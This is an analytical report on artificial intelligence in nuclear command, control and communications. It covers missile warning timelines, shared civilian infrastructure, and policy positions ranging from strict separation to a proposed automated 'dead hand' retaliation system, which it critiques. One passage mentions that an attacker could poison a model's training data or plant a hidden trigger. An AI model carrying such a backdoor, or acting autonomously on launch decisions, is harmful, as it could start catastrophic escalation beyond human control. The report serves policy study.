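# Separating AI in Nuclear and Missile Command from Civilian Systems

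## What nuclear command is, where AI enters it and what it shares with civilian systems

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures, sensors, networks and facilities through which a state's leaders learn of an attack, decide what to do, and send or withhold orders to nuclear forces. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse intelligence and plan operations, and the US command in charge of nuclear weapons intends to use it in NC3 too. Some of that AI, and some of the networks and satellites that support it, also serve companies, hospitals and the general public. One proposed remedy is to keep AI out of attack warning, decisions to use weapons and the execution of those decisions, and to keep these functions off infrastructure that civilians share. Whether this strict separation would reduce the danger depends on how the command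 system works.

Most of the public detail concerns the United States. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, list five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces and managing them. They divide the architecture into sensors, command posts, communications and the nuclear forces themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), some estimates put the number of separate systems at 250. The armed services added them over decades without an overall design. The architecture must ensure that a valid presidential order always gets through and that a weapon never goes off without one, and these demands are in tension. Warning software has a similar problem, since a filter strict enough to stop every false alarm might also stop a true one.

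China's nuclear command system is simpler and newer than the American one, with little Cold War equipment to retrofit, while India and Pakistan concentrate command in fewer places (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*). Findings about American satellites or procedures may not apply to these countries.

### One warning, minute by minute

A missile fired from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States. According to a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, an American infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust one minute after launch. The missile's engines burn for four to seven minutes. The satellite immediately sends its data to several centres, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD, a joint US-Canadian body), US Strategic Command (STRATCOM, which runs the nuclear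 forces) and the Pentagon's command centre.

Software does the first sorting, automatically generating an alert if the heat signature or trajectory crosses a preset threshold, as Saltini and colleagues describe. A 2011 STRATCOM instruction, which the command may since have replaced, gives a fuller account. Hayes (2026) obtained a redacted copy and summarised it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. The instruction divides the work into detection (distinguishing a launch from the aurora, solar glare and interference), discrimination (deciding whether the launch threatens anyone the United States protects) and notification. It also acknowledges that operators can adjust the rate of false reports but can never reduce it to zero.

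The main protection against a false report is dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service defines it as drawing on two independent sources of information that use different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. Sunlight on a cloud may fool a heat sensor, but it should not produce a radar track. Waiting for the second source causes a delay, because the satellite sees the missile while its engines burn, whereas the large ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain, Massachusetts and California pick it up later, in the middle of its flight.

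It is less clear how strictly the rule restrains people. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert goes out only once two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, allows that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president. The two accounts are consistent if the rule governs the formal assessment of an attack, while officers start preparing after the first sensor detects a threat. In that case, a fault in one sensor could trigger preparations, though it should not be enough by itself to confirm an attack.

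Officers next hold a series of conferences over secure lines. The early ones assess the warning data, a missile attack conference follows if the evidence of an attack grows stronger, and a final one oversees any order. At some point in this sequence they contact the president, who has sole authority to order a launch. An article in New Politics quotes the journalist Annie Jacobsen's figure of six minutes for the president to deliberate. This is her estimate, not an official limit, but it shows roughly how little time there is. A military aide carries the strike options in a briefcase, and the president uses codes on a card to prove their identity.

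The Pentagon command centre and STRATCOM then turn the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and send it by several radio and satellite routes at once. In the underground launch centres of the older Minuteman II missile, the crew heard an alarm, received the coded message over loudspeakers, checked that it was real and unlocked a small red safe. The whole sequence took less than five minutes, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. In a declassified 1975 study by the research institute RAND, published by the National Security Archive (2019), Minuteman missiles reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis stresses that nobody can countermand the order afterwards if it turns out to have been based on a false alarm.

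If an incoming missile flies for thirty minutes, detection takes one minute, and retaliatory missiles take seven minutes from the decision to reach high altitude, about twenty-two minutes remain for radar confirmation, the conferences, finding and briefing the president, and the decision itself. Hays gives a range of fifteen to thirty minutes' warning for intercontinental attacks. With fifteen minutes' warning, about seven remain, and a missile from a submarine near the coast may leave even fewer.

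This deadline exists only if the president wants to fire the silo-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. A president could also wait for the first explosions, or ride out the attack and retaliate with submarines. Hays notes that US plans include elements of all three options and that Washington deliberately keeps its preference ambiguous. The shortage of time therefore results from policy as well as physics, and faster software is only one way to relieve it.

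### Missile defence runs on a different clock

Firing an interceptor at an incoming missile is different from launching a nuclear weapon, though discussions of "AI and missiles" often conflate the two. An interceptor must be launched while the incoming missile is still in flight, which for short-range missiles allows a few minutes or less. Armed forces therefore automated parts of missile defence long ago. The US Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have modes in which the computer selects and engages targets unless an operator stops it. The AN/TPY-2, a transportable American radar, uses algorithms to distinguish a warhead from the other objects flying with it, and can guide interceptors towards the warhead.

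The two missions also tolerate error differently. In the 2011 STRATCOM instruction that Hayes analyses, strategic warning, which could lead to a nuclear order, must be unambiguous. For missiles within a region, commanders adopted "assured" warning, which means reporting as fast as possible and accepting more false reports. That is sensible when the usual response is to take shelter or fire an interceptor, but it would be reckless as a rule for alerting the president.

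Nuclear warning and missile defense share equipment. The upgraded early-warning radars in Greenland, California and England have two primary missions, to warn of a ballistic missile attack on North America and to supply tracking data for interceptors. A classifier installed to improve interception could end up next to, or inside, the processing that supports nuclear warning. In 2011, STRATCOM managed this overlap administratively, with one office controlling the warning system's architecture and procedures through review and configuration boards so that nobody could alter a part without the others knowing.

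### Where AI already is, and where nobody has shown it to be

"AI" covers very different kinds of software, and the risk depends on which kind is used. A rule-based system follows conditions written by an engineer. For example, it might raise an alert if the heat exceeds a set value and the track bends in a certain way. The same input always gives the same output, and an investigator can trace the reason. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), early-warning systems identify launches and trajectories this way and pass the results to human operators for validation. The technology is decades old. American air-defence computers processed radar data in the 1950s, and by the 1970s warning satellites were automatically recognising infrared signatures to pick out missile plumes from the background.

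A trained classifier learns its rule from examples. Engineers give it many labelled images or signals and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Modern classifiers use neural networks with many layers and do well on images, sound and radio signals. Because no engineer wrote the rule down, nobody can simply read it. Classifiers also do poorly on cases that the examples did not cover. This is a serious problem in nuclear warning, because there are no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack to train on.

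Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text and produce text in reply. They can summarise reports, draft plans and write code. They are not well suited to reading infrared sensors, and are more likely to influence a nuclear decision by helping to prepare the intelligence assessments a leader reads. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, judged the models of September 2025 too brittle and opaque for that work.

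The public evidence of use is uneven across the tasks:

- In sensor processing, Mishra and Reiner cite Pathfinder, a NORAD system that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Hays reports that the US military is exploring AI to separate real threats from space debris and solar reflections. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with it for telling missile trajectories apart in cluttered surroundings.
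- In cybersecurity, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts who wrote on nuclear AI in 2024, told War on the Rocks two years later that work on AI for defending NC3 networks was going ahead. They added that nuclear uses as a whole were taking a back seat at the Pentagon to conventional planning, intelligence and office work.
- Planning and decision support already rely on a good deal of software. Saltini and colleagues describe programs at STRATCOM and NORAD that present options and their consequences, and others that compose the launch message once a person has decided. They expect AI to generate and re-rank strike options as new intelligence arrives, but they infer this from official priorities and do not document a fielded system.

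Accounts differ on how far integration has gone. Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with what General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025. He said the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and spoke of opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". Saltini and colleagues go further and call it highly likely that integration of the newest AI has begun. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have put models into US nuclear weapons laboratories. This evidence is weak because those laboratories research warheads and materials and do not run the command system.

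Public sources document an intention to use AI around nuclear decisions, but not its use at the points of decision. Hays states that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision nodes of NC3, and Cotton ruled out any arrangement without a human. The lack of public evidence proves less here than it would elsewhere, because figures on how well NC3 performs remain classified and the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* calls the methods for assessing AI-enabled parts opaque. An outsider could not tell whether the military had tested a system thoroughly or hardly at all.

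Shanahan worries more about AI influencing nuclear command indirectly, and his argument for this is stronger than his claim about intentions. For example, an image classifier flags vehicles at a missile base, an analyst uses a language model to condense forty reports into one page, and the page reaches a nuclear adviser. An organisation chart would show no AI in NC3, and the adviser may not know that AI shaped the page. A ban that covered only AI formally within NC3 would not prevent this.

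### What command shares with everyone else

Two kinds of sharing matter, and writers on nuclear risk often discuss only one. Entanglement, the mixing of nuclear with non-nuclear military systems, is normal. Most US NC3 systems also support conventional missions, and the hardened communications satellites built to survive a nuclear war have carried mainly conventional traffic. Shared infrastructure means power, telecoms, satellites, cloud computing, software or AI models that serve both weapons command and civilians. The evidence for shared infrastructure is good for some of these layers and indirect for others.

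| Layer | Documented example | What the example covers |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | Cortino and Murphy describe a command network that relies on both government and commercial infrastructure | NC3 itself |
| Satellites | GPS satellites, which civilians use for navigation and timing, carry most of the US sensors that detect nuclear explosions, as Hays notes | NC3 itself |
| Cloud | The US Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System uses cloud computing to shorten the time from sensor to weapon, also in Hays | Conventional forces; the Air Force has not formally brought it into nuclear operations |
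| General-purpose models | OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the public also uses, work with US nuclear weapons laboratories, as Saltini and colleagues report | Weapons research, not NC3 |
| Software suppliers | In 2020 a corrupted update of SolarWinds network software, a product common in private companies, reached business networks of the US Department of Energy, which oversees the weapons laboratories | A nuclear agency's office systems, not NC3 |
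| Power | US bases generally buy their electricity from the civilian grid and keep generators for outages | Military bases in general |

Each example shows a connection between military and civilian users, and such connections can cause several kinds of harm. Some faults deprive a command centre of information. If a GPS satellite fails, the explosion sensor aboard fails too, and losing power or a phone line tends to have a similar effect. Other faults give the centre false information, such as a report of an explosion that never happened. To do that, a fault has to alter the data, or the software that interprets them, and leave the result looking normal. Faults in software updates, merged sensor feeds and AI models can do this more easily than a power failure can.

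The telecoms layer sends warning messages over several routes in parallel, according to the 2011 instruction in Hayes. The fast route, which carries everyday peacetime traffic, would not survive an attack, while a slower one is built to. When both copies of a message arrive, a processor deletes the duplicate. This protects well against a cut line but not against a message that was wrong when it left the sensor, because both copies contain the same error.

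Nuclear command will probably share more with civilian systems in the future. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon has sought to use commercial systems for future NC3. The Pentagon is also moving missile warning from a few large satellites to many smaller ones. Today's infrared warning and nuclear communications satellites have passed a formal certification, a rigorous check that they will do exactly what their designers intended and introduce no ambiguity into the chain of command. Hays warns that networks of newer satellites, which may contribute to NC3 without certification, are being launched faster than anyone is working out how to certify them. He raises, but does not answer, the question of how much weight an officer should give to their lower-quality data.

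### In, on and out of the loop

Governments usually describe their safeguards against automation by how much control a person has over the machine. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. A Minuteman missile, for example, stays in its silo until two officers have checked the order and acted on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it, as Patriot does in its automatic mode. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone being able to approve or halt the particular action, as a simple landmine does.

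The phrase "human in the loop" is used more loosely in politics. Cortino and Murphy explain it as the premise that humans are the authoritative and morally responsible decision-makers on lethal force. Because this premise is about responsibility, a state could affirm it while automating nearly everything that leads up to the decision. The United States goes further by promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. Read literally, "informing" includes the warning chain. But software in that chain already issues some alerts on its own at a preset threshold, and people validate them afterwards, so the scope of the promise depends largely on which steps count as critical.

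None of these terms describes the quality of the information the human sees. A president who alone can order a launch, and has six minutes to decide based on what a screen shows, is fully in the loop, but the decision may still be catastrophic if the screen is wrong.

### Misidentified targets and false pictures

One of two separate fears about AI in weapons command is misidentification. The sensor delivers an accurate image or signal, but the software mislabels a hospital as a headquarters or an airliner as a bomber. The fault lies in the classifier, its training examples or the database behind it. This can happen even on a sealed military network with no civilian connection.

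The other is a false picture that arrives through shared software, signals or data. This can happen even if the classifier works perfectly or the system contains no AI. A corrupted update, a falsified timing signal or a faulty commercial data feed changes what the commanders see, and they reason correctly from bad information. The worst version is a common-cause failure, in which one fault corrupts several supposedly independent systems at once. Dual phenomenology protects against a heat sensor and a radar making the same mistake by coincidence, but much less so if the data from both pass through the same faulty software before reaching the screen.

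The two parts of strict separation address different fears. Removing AI from warning and targeting eliminates the classifier that could misidentify an object, but leaves the shared network in place. Moving command onto dedicated networks closes some routes for a false picture, but doesn't fix a bad classifier. A single AI model that fused satellite and radar data would raise both problems, because a misidentification would affect every sensor's contribution to the picture at once. If the military adapted that model from one the public uses, the flaw might have entered long before any officer saw the model.

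## The positions on keeping AI out of weapons command

Nearly everyone who writes about AI and nuclear weapons agrees that a computer should not decide to launch them. They disagree about the work that leads up to the decision: reading the sensors, judging whether an attack is under way, drawing up options and presenting them to a president. Some want to keep AI out of that work, at least for now, and others would allow it only for certain tasks. STRATCOM wants AI to support the people who decide. Two American deterrence specialists have proposed a system that could retaliate by itself.

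### The argument for strict separation

The case for strict separation rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can undo a nuclear launch made in error.
2. No data from a real nuclear attack exist with which to train an AI system or test it.
3. AI systems fail in ways that people struggle to predict or explain, and several systems can fail together.
4. Infrastructure that command shares with civilians lets faults and attacks spread from one to the other.

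If all four hold, AI should stay out of warning, decision and execution, and those functions should stay off shared infrastructure.

Nuclear command differs from most of the work that people already hand to machines because its mistakes can be irreversible. In *Delegating Destruction*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) contrast it with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped around a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but nobody could fully repair the damage from even one nuclear weapon.

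The lack of data is as much a problem for testing as for training. As the security scholar Herbert Lin (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an engineer can recognise a wrong answer only by checking it against the truth. For a nuclear attack, there is no truth to check against. Invented data are a poor substitute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which records a workshop of nuclear and AI specialists, describes the danger of a language model making up nuclear crises, training on them, and then advising people in a real one.

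Opacity makes this worse, because nobody can simply read a trained system's rules. Lin adds that machine learning is fundamentally statistical, so it can establish that a signal resembles past launches but cannot, without other techniques, explain what caused the signal. Warning systems may also fail together. Two systems that learned from the same examples, or that engineers adapted from the same model, would probably have the same blind spots, so their agreement would be weak evidence that a warning was correct.

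Secrecy may hide failures even from the people responsible for fixing them. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, observes that a judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal citation, but in war the truth is often unavailable, and classification rules keep outsiders from the data they would need to find the error. Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, writes about military AI in general, but nuclear warning is more secret than most military uses and offers fewer real events to learn from.

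The premise about sharing applies to AI models as well as cables and satellites. The Federation of American Scientists warns that because conventional and nuclear forces use many of the same systems, people could end up using a model for nuclear purposes it wasn't built for. AI might also enter nuclear systems by default, as ordinary software comes to depend on it. An attacker could corrupt a model's training data or plant a hidden trigger in a model that otherwise behaves normally.

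The argument from these premises to a ban is precautionary. If nobody can estimate how likely a failure is, and a failure could destroy whole societies, forbidding this use of AI is safer than trying to manage it. Shanahan writes that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle than AI in nuclear operations, though he does not call for a general ban.

Some of the premises are stronger than others. The one about data is convincing for a full-scale attack with jamming and decoys, because no sensor has ever recorded one. It is weaker for the narrower task of recognising a missile's exhaust, because test launches and space launches provide real examples. The premise about irreversibility also applies to missing a real attack, which a country cannot undo either.

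A ban reduces the danger only if command is safer without AI than with it, and the argument's four premises leave out that comparison. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system warned of incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. Supporters of separation can cite this as a case of a sceptical human preventing a possible disaster, but opponents can reply that the false alarm came from a system without modern AI.

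### Who wants exclusion and who wants a halt

Full exclusion seems to have few, if any, prominent advocates in print. One reason may be that a literal ban would cover trivial uses. Lin points out that staff in nuclear command offices already use AI when they write reports on word processors that suggest the end of a sentence, and that nobody objects to this.

The texts that come closest don't call for keeping AI out of weapons command entirely. In July 2026, more than 200 people met at the Vatican, including Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), the declaration they adopted, states that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch and calls for a treaty against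 the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. The word "reckless" implies that some integration would be acceptable, but the declaration gives no test for telling which.

The participants asked nuclear states to review their forces for weaknesses that AI could exploit, but did not ask them to move command off infrastructure that civilians use. They also urged those states to lower alert levels, extend decision time and move away from launching on warning. These steps would make a false alarm less dangerous whether or not AI caused it, so they address the irreversibility premise without removing any software.

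In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a report for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, Alice Saltini (2023) asks nuclear-weapon states to agree quickly on a moratorium on high-risk models only. Her work is sometimes read as a call to keep AI out of nuclear command, but for other models she recommends talks between governments on keeping humans in control. In its summary of the report, the think tank specifies that the moratorium would last until states had developed and agreed on a comprehensive way of assessing the risks. It adds that the views are Saltini's and not necessarily those of the network or its members.

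Saltini set a stricter condition in a commentary for the European Leadership Network. She concludes that states should keep neural networks out of critical NC3 systems until the technology is fully explainable. She imagines a deep-learning system that makes a false detection. In her scenario, some people blame an unusual mix of a routine submarine drill and odd atmospheric conditions, but nobody can find out exactly what misled the system.

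Governments could agree on a risk framework in a few years and end the moratorium, but full explainability might never arrive. If Lin is right that machine learning alone cannot give causal explanations, a halt tied to explainability could become a permanent ban on neural networks in the most sensitive functions. That would be close to the AI half of strict separation, although older rule-based software could stay. In a later brief, *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) accepts that cautious integration can bring some benefits in collecting intelligence and following a developing situation.

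### Limits set function by function

Many specialists think the question of whether AI belongs in nuclear command is too broad to answer. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists compares the general debate to theology, with people taking sides based on what they already believe about nuclear weapons. He finds the argument more constructive when they discuss particular uses. A sceptic of nuclear automation may not object to software that predicts when a missile part will wear out. Wolfsthal suggests starting with the uses that nearly all informed people would find unacceptable, instead of rating each of the 250 or so systems.

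In February 2025, the Federation brought together thirty people from government, research institutes, universities and philanthropy to try this. They concluded that AI helps most where the stakes are low, success is easy to measure, real data exist and people can check the results. The table compares their views with those of Shanahan and Lin.

| Function | Judgement | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
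| Logistics and maintenance | Low risk, according to the workshop. Lin also thinks AI could help here | People can check a prediction before acting on it |
| Warhead design, weapon safety and security | Clear value and minimal risk, according to Shanahan | The work takes place behind the scenes |
| Combining sensor data for early warning | Low stakes with rule-based software, according to the workshop | Participants saw more risk once generative AI came into the discussion |
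| War planning and targeting | Higher risk, according to the workshop. Lin thinks AI may help with peacetime planning, such as cruise missile routes | Plans need large amounts of reliable data about an adversary |
| Advice to leaders during a crisis | Higher risk, according to the workshop | Little time for checking, and the presentation can sway the choice |
| Authority to launch | Off limits, according to the Federation. Shanahan and Lin also insist on a human decision | Humans must remain responsible for nuclear use |

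These are the opinions of informed people, not measured failure rates. The entry for early warning is the most doubtful. The workshop counted early warning as low-stakes because today's early-warning software follows written rules, but some participants worried about using AI in any real-time analysis of a developing situation. A neural network doing the same job would be a natural candidate for Saltini's moratorium.

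Lin offers a more general test. An application carries less risk if little depends on it, companies already pursue something similar, people have time to review the output, and there are clear criteria for judging it. It should also be possible to isolate the system if it fails and to limit the damage. Predicting when a pump will break easily meets these conditions, but judging in three minutes whether an attack is real meets almost none of them.

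Small design choices could matter as much as which functions AI performs. Wolfsthal contrasts a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red box reading "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same satellite image, but the red box would push a leader towards action. An AI system that chose the wording would influence the decision even if it recommended nothing.

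Shanahan's main reservation is that AI outside nuclear command could influence it indirectly. He wants each state to map and study the routes this influence could take before relying on any list of approved uses. He would also require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. If the studies found severe combined effects, he would accept outright prohibitions. This approach depends on research that he says has hardly begun. Workshop participants likewise knew of no agreed American guidance or measures for judging a proposal to add AI to NC3.

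Governments also use "human control" to mean different things. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) paper *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) notes that one state may mean a human in the loop, another a human on the loop, and a third some other arrangement. SIPRI therefore wants analysts to find out what each state means and which systems it has in mind, so that they can work out what kind of governance is possible.

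Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, considers a human in the loop necessary but not enough. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he calls for a formal and ideally binding commitment to human control over nuclear use, along with independent audits and technical barriers against AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a second roundtable, which again identified both dangers for policy to reduce and areas where AI might be useful.

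### AI in support while humans decide

STRATCOM's position starts from the weaknesses of the present system. General Cotton promised the Senate that AI would speed up decisions but "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans", as quoted by Shanahan. He had earlier named secure communications as another use. His public statements are short, and most of the detailed reasoning comes from outside analysts.

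The case for using AI in weapons command has three parts, one of which is better detection. Sensors produce more data than people can read, and software could pick out a faint track or reconcile conflicting reports faster than officers can. Schwartz and Horowitz, who survey this literature, add that AI could search a state's own command system for weaknesses before an enemy found them. They also note that faster processing matters less against an adversary with a small arsenal, because there is less data to process.

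Another part is time, since the president has longer to think if software shortens the assessment. But AI can save time only in processing, conferences and briefings, because a faster computer does not bring a missile within range of the ground radars any sooner. Some participants in the Federation's workshop feared that quick analysis would instead encourage quick decisions and speed up the whole conflict.

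People under extreme stress misread evidence and fix on their first interpretation. Some workshop participants thought AI could offset such biases by presenting the facts in a more balanced way. Shanahan agrees that humans will always be highly fallible, but denies that this automatically makes AI the right answer.

Much of the argument for strict separation doesn't apply to STRATCOM's position, because it leaves the irreversible step to a person. Its weakness is that this person depends on the machine. Lin describes a chain in which AI does everything from interpreting satellite data to giving the leader a confident recommendation, and the leader has no other information to judge it by. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, would make the leader even less likely to challenge the recommendation.

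The same benefits might be available without AI. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing every proposal with changes in doctrine, organisation or simpler technology. Lin gives the example of a state without silo-based missiles, which would have less reason to launch on warning and run less risk from a mistaken alert. He takes no position on whether the United States should give them up, but the example weakens the argument from time because a change of forces could ease the deadline without new software.

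### The case for automated retaliation

The most prominent American argument for automation comes from Adam Lowther, a deterrence scholar, and Curtis McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) begins with the shrinking time available to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers of the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, and missiles cut this to half an hour or less. The paper quotes a RAND engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles may escape detection for much of their flight. If the president has no time to decide, an enemy may believe that a surprise attack could succeed, which weakens deterrence.

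Lowther and McGiffin considered three other ways out:

- The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways, and decide afterwards. This would mean accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders.
- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. They call this contrary to American values but possibly better than the destruction of American society.
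- It could place missiles close to its adversaries, so that they faced the same shortage of time and had a reason to negotiate. They credit this kind of pressure with producing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

Their fourth option was an AI-based command system. They did not insist on it in 2019, and wrote that they mainly wanted the problem of shrinking time to be taken seriously.

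They were firmer five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), which describes how the system would work. After an election, the new president would review a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. Staff would enter these choices into the system. In manual mode, AI would process warning data and show the president the earlier choice that best fitted the attack, but the president would still make the decision. In automatic mode, the system would detect the incoming weapons, match the attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary so.

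Part of this proposal has merit regardless of automation. Lowther and McGiffin say that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and would face the decision without having practised it. A president who had thought through the scenarios in peacetime would probably decide better under pressure. The manual mode is essentially a version of STRATCOM's position.

Lowther and McGiffin insist that AI would have no decision-making authority even in automatic mode, because the president would have chosen every response beforehand. But the software would still have to determine whether an attack is happening and which scenario it resembles, and a mistake in either could start a nuclear war. Lin writes that no one has seriously proposed letting a computer make the actual launch decision. That is true of Lowther and McGiffin's plan only if the president's choice months earlier counts as the launch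 decision.

They propose using redundancy to protect against error. Several algorithms of different design would examine the same data, and the system would pass on a result only if all of them agreed. Any disagreement would bring in a human. They compare the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. The redundancy protects against a flaw in one algorithm, but not against bad data that all of them receive.

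Lin discusses an accident that illustrates the gap. In November 1979 a training tape ended up in an operational US warning computer and caused a false alarm, and someone had to look beyond the sensor data to realise that there was no attack. A realistic tape contains the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so an AI judging only those data would almost certainly have reported an attack. Several algorithms would probably have agreed, and Lowther and McGiffin's rule does not require asking a person when algorithms agree.

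#### The Soviet precedent

Lowther and McGiffin take the name "dead hand" from a system the Soviet Union built late in the Cold War, officially called Perimeter. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once Perimeter was activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether a communications link to the leadership still worked. A failed link was taken to mean that the leaders had died, and Perimeter then passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

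Accounts differ on how much the system left to that officer. In their 2024 article, Lowther and McGiffin write that a loss of contact triggers the launch of special missiles, which then transmit launch codes to the nuclear forces. They don't mention the explosion sensors or the officer. The two descriptions are compatible if the officer's order launched the special missiles, which would make the system semi-automatic. A former commander of Russia's missile forces has said that Perimeter has been improved and still works.

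Perimeter is a weaker precedent for the American proposal than the shared name suggests. Perimeter required nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, so a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds or a training tape of incoming missiles could not by itself have set it off. The automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose would respond when incoming weapons were detected, before anything had exploded. Perimeter may have reduced the pressure to launch early, because Soviet leaders could wait out an alarm knowing that retaliation would follow their deaths. Lowther and McGiffin mention this benefit, but a system that fires on warning would lose it.

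#### Would automation make threats more believable?

Lowther and McGiffin want automation to deter an attack on the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, reply that an aggressor could also use automation to make its threats believable. A threat against a nuclear-armed opponent over a limited dispute is normally hard to believe, since carrying it out would invite destruction. A computer would not hold back for that reason unless someone programmed it to. A leader who hands the decision to a machine resembles a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window, so that only the other driver can swerve.

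*Delegating Destruction* reports three survey experiments in Britain that tested the idea. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version he keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed his orders.

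| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Design | Each person read one version | Each person read one version, with softer wording | Each MP read both versions, in random order |
| Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO acts | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
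| Support for defying the threat | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 percentage points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9% of the others. But between 42% and 47% supported defying him, depending on the version. Automation did not significantly increase respondents' sense of threat from Russia or their support for military spending. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected it to increase both, which they saw as longer-term harms to the country making the threat.

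The second survey left out the original text's explicit statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Without that statement, the automated threat remained more believable, but it no longer clearly made people more willing to back down.

The results from Parliament are harder to interpret. MPs became less willing to defy Putin even though they thought nuclear use no more likely. The theory predicts that people back down because they find the threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about how a machine would behave, or thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make retreat easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them. In their magazine article, they write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents readier to yield, without mentioning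 that they found no difference in credibility among MPs.

The evidence therefore modestly supports the idea that automation could help someone win a confrontation. It is less relevant to Lowther and McGiffin's own purpose, because no version tested whether automation would deter a nuclear attack on the country that owned the system. The respondents also knew that the machine was switched on, which a real government might doubt. Schwartz and Horowitz strongly oppose adopting such systems and present the findings as a warning about what other states may be tempted to do. If they are right, a state could want automation because it looks dangerous, and proof that it caused accidents would not necessarily dissuade that state.

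### Five questions of fact

The positions rest partly on values, such as whether a machine should ever have a part in killing on this scale. Much of the disagreement, though, turns on matters that evidence could help to settle:

1. **Misidentification.** How often does AI mistake civilian objects for military ones, and do people working without it make fewer such mistakes? If AI were clearly more accurate, a ban could cost civilian lives.
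2. **False warning.** Can a fault in shared equipment produce a convincing report of a nuclear attack, or would it usually just cut off information? The case for moving command off shared networks is much stronger if it can.
3. **Escalation.** Could an attack on a cloud service or satellite that command also uses lead to nuclear war when the attacker intended nothing of the kind? This danger could remain even if states removed every AI model from command.
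4. **Human correction.** Would an officer or a president with a few minutes to act notice that the machine was wrong and overrule it? STRATCOM's position depends on this more than on anything else.
5. **Feasibility.** Can a state still build a command system without AI or shared infrastructure, and could its rivals check that it had? Lin doubts the second, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot see what code a computer runs.

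## What international bodies and agreements say

No treaty restricts the use of AI in nuclear command. So far governments have adopted only UN resolutions and political declarations. Most of these call for human control over nuclear weapons but let each state decide where to use AI, and none requires strict separation. They also differ in how much of the command system they cover. A commitment that covers only the launch decision, for example, does not limit AI in the warning that precedes it.

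### Resolution 80/23, paragraph by paragraph

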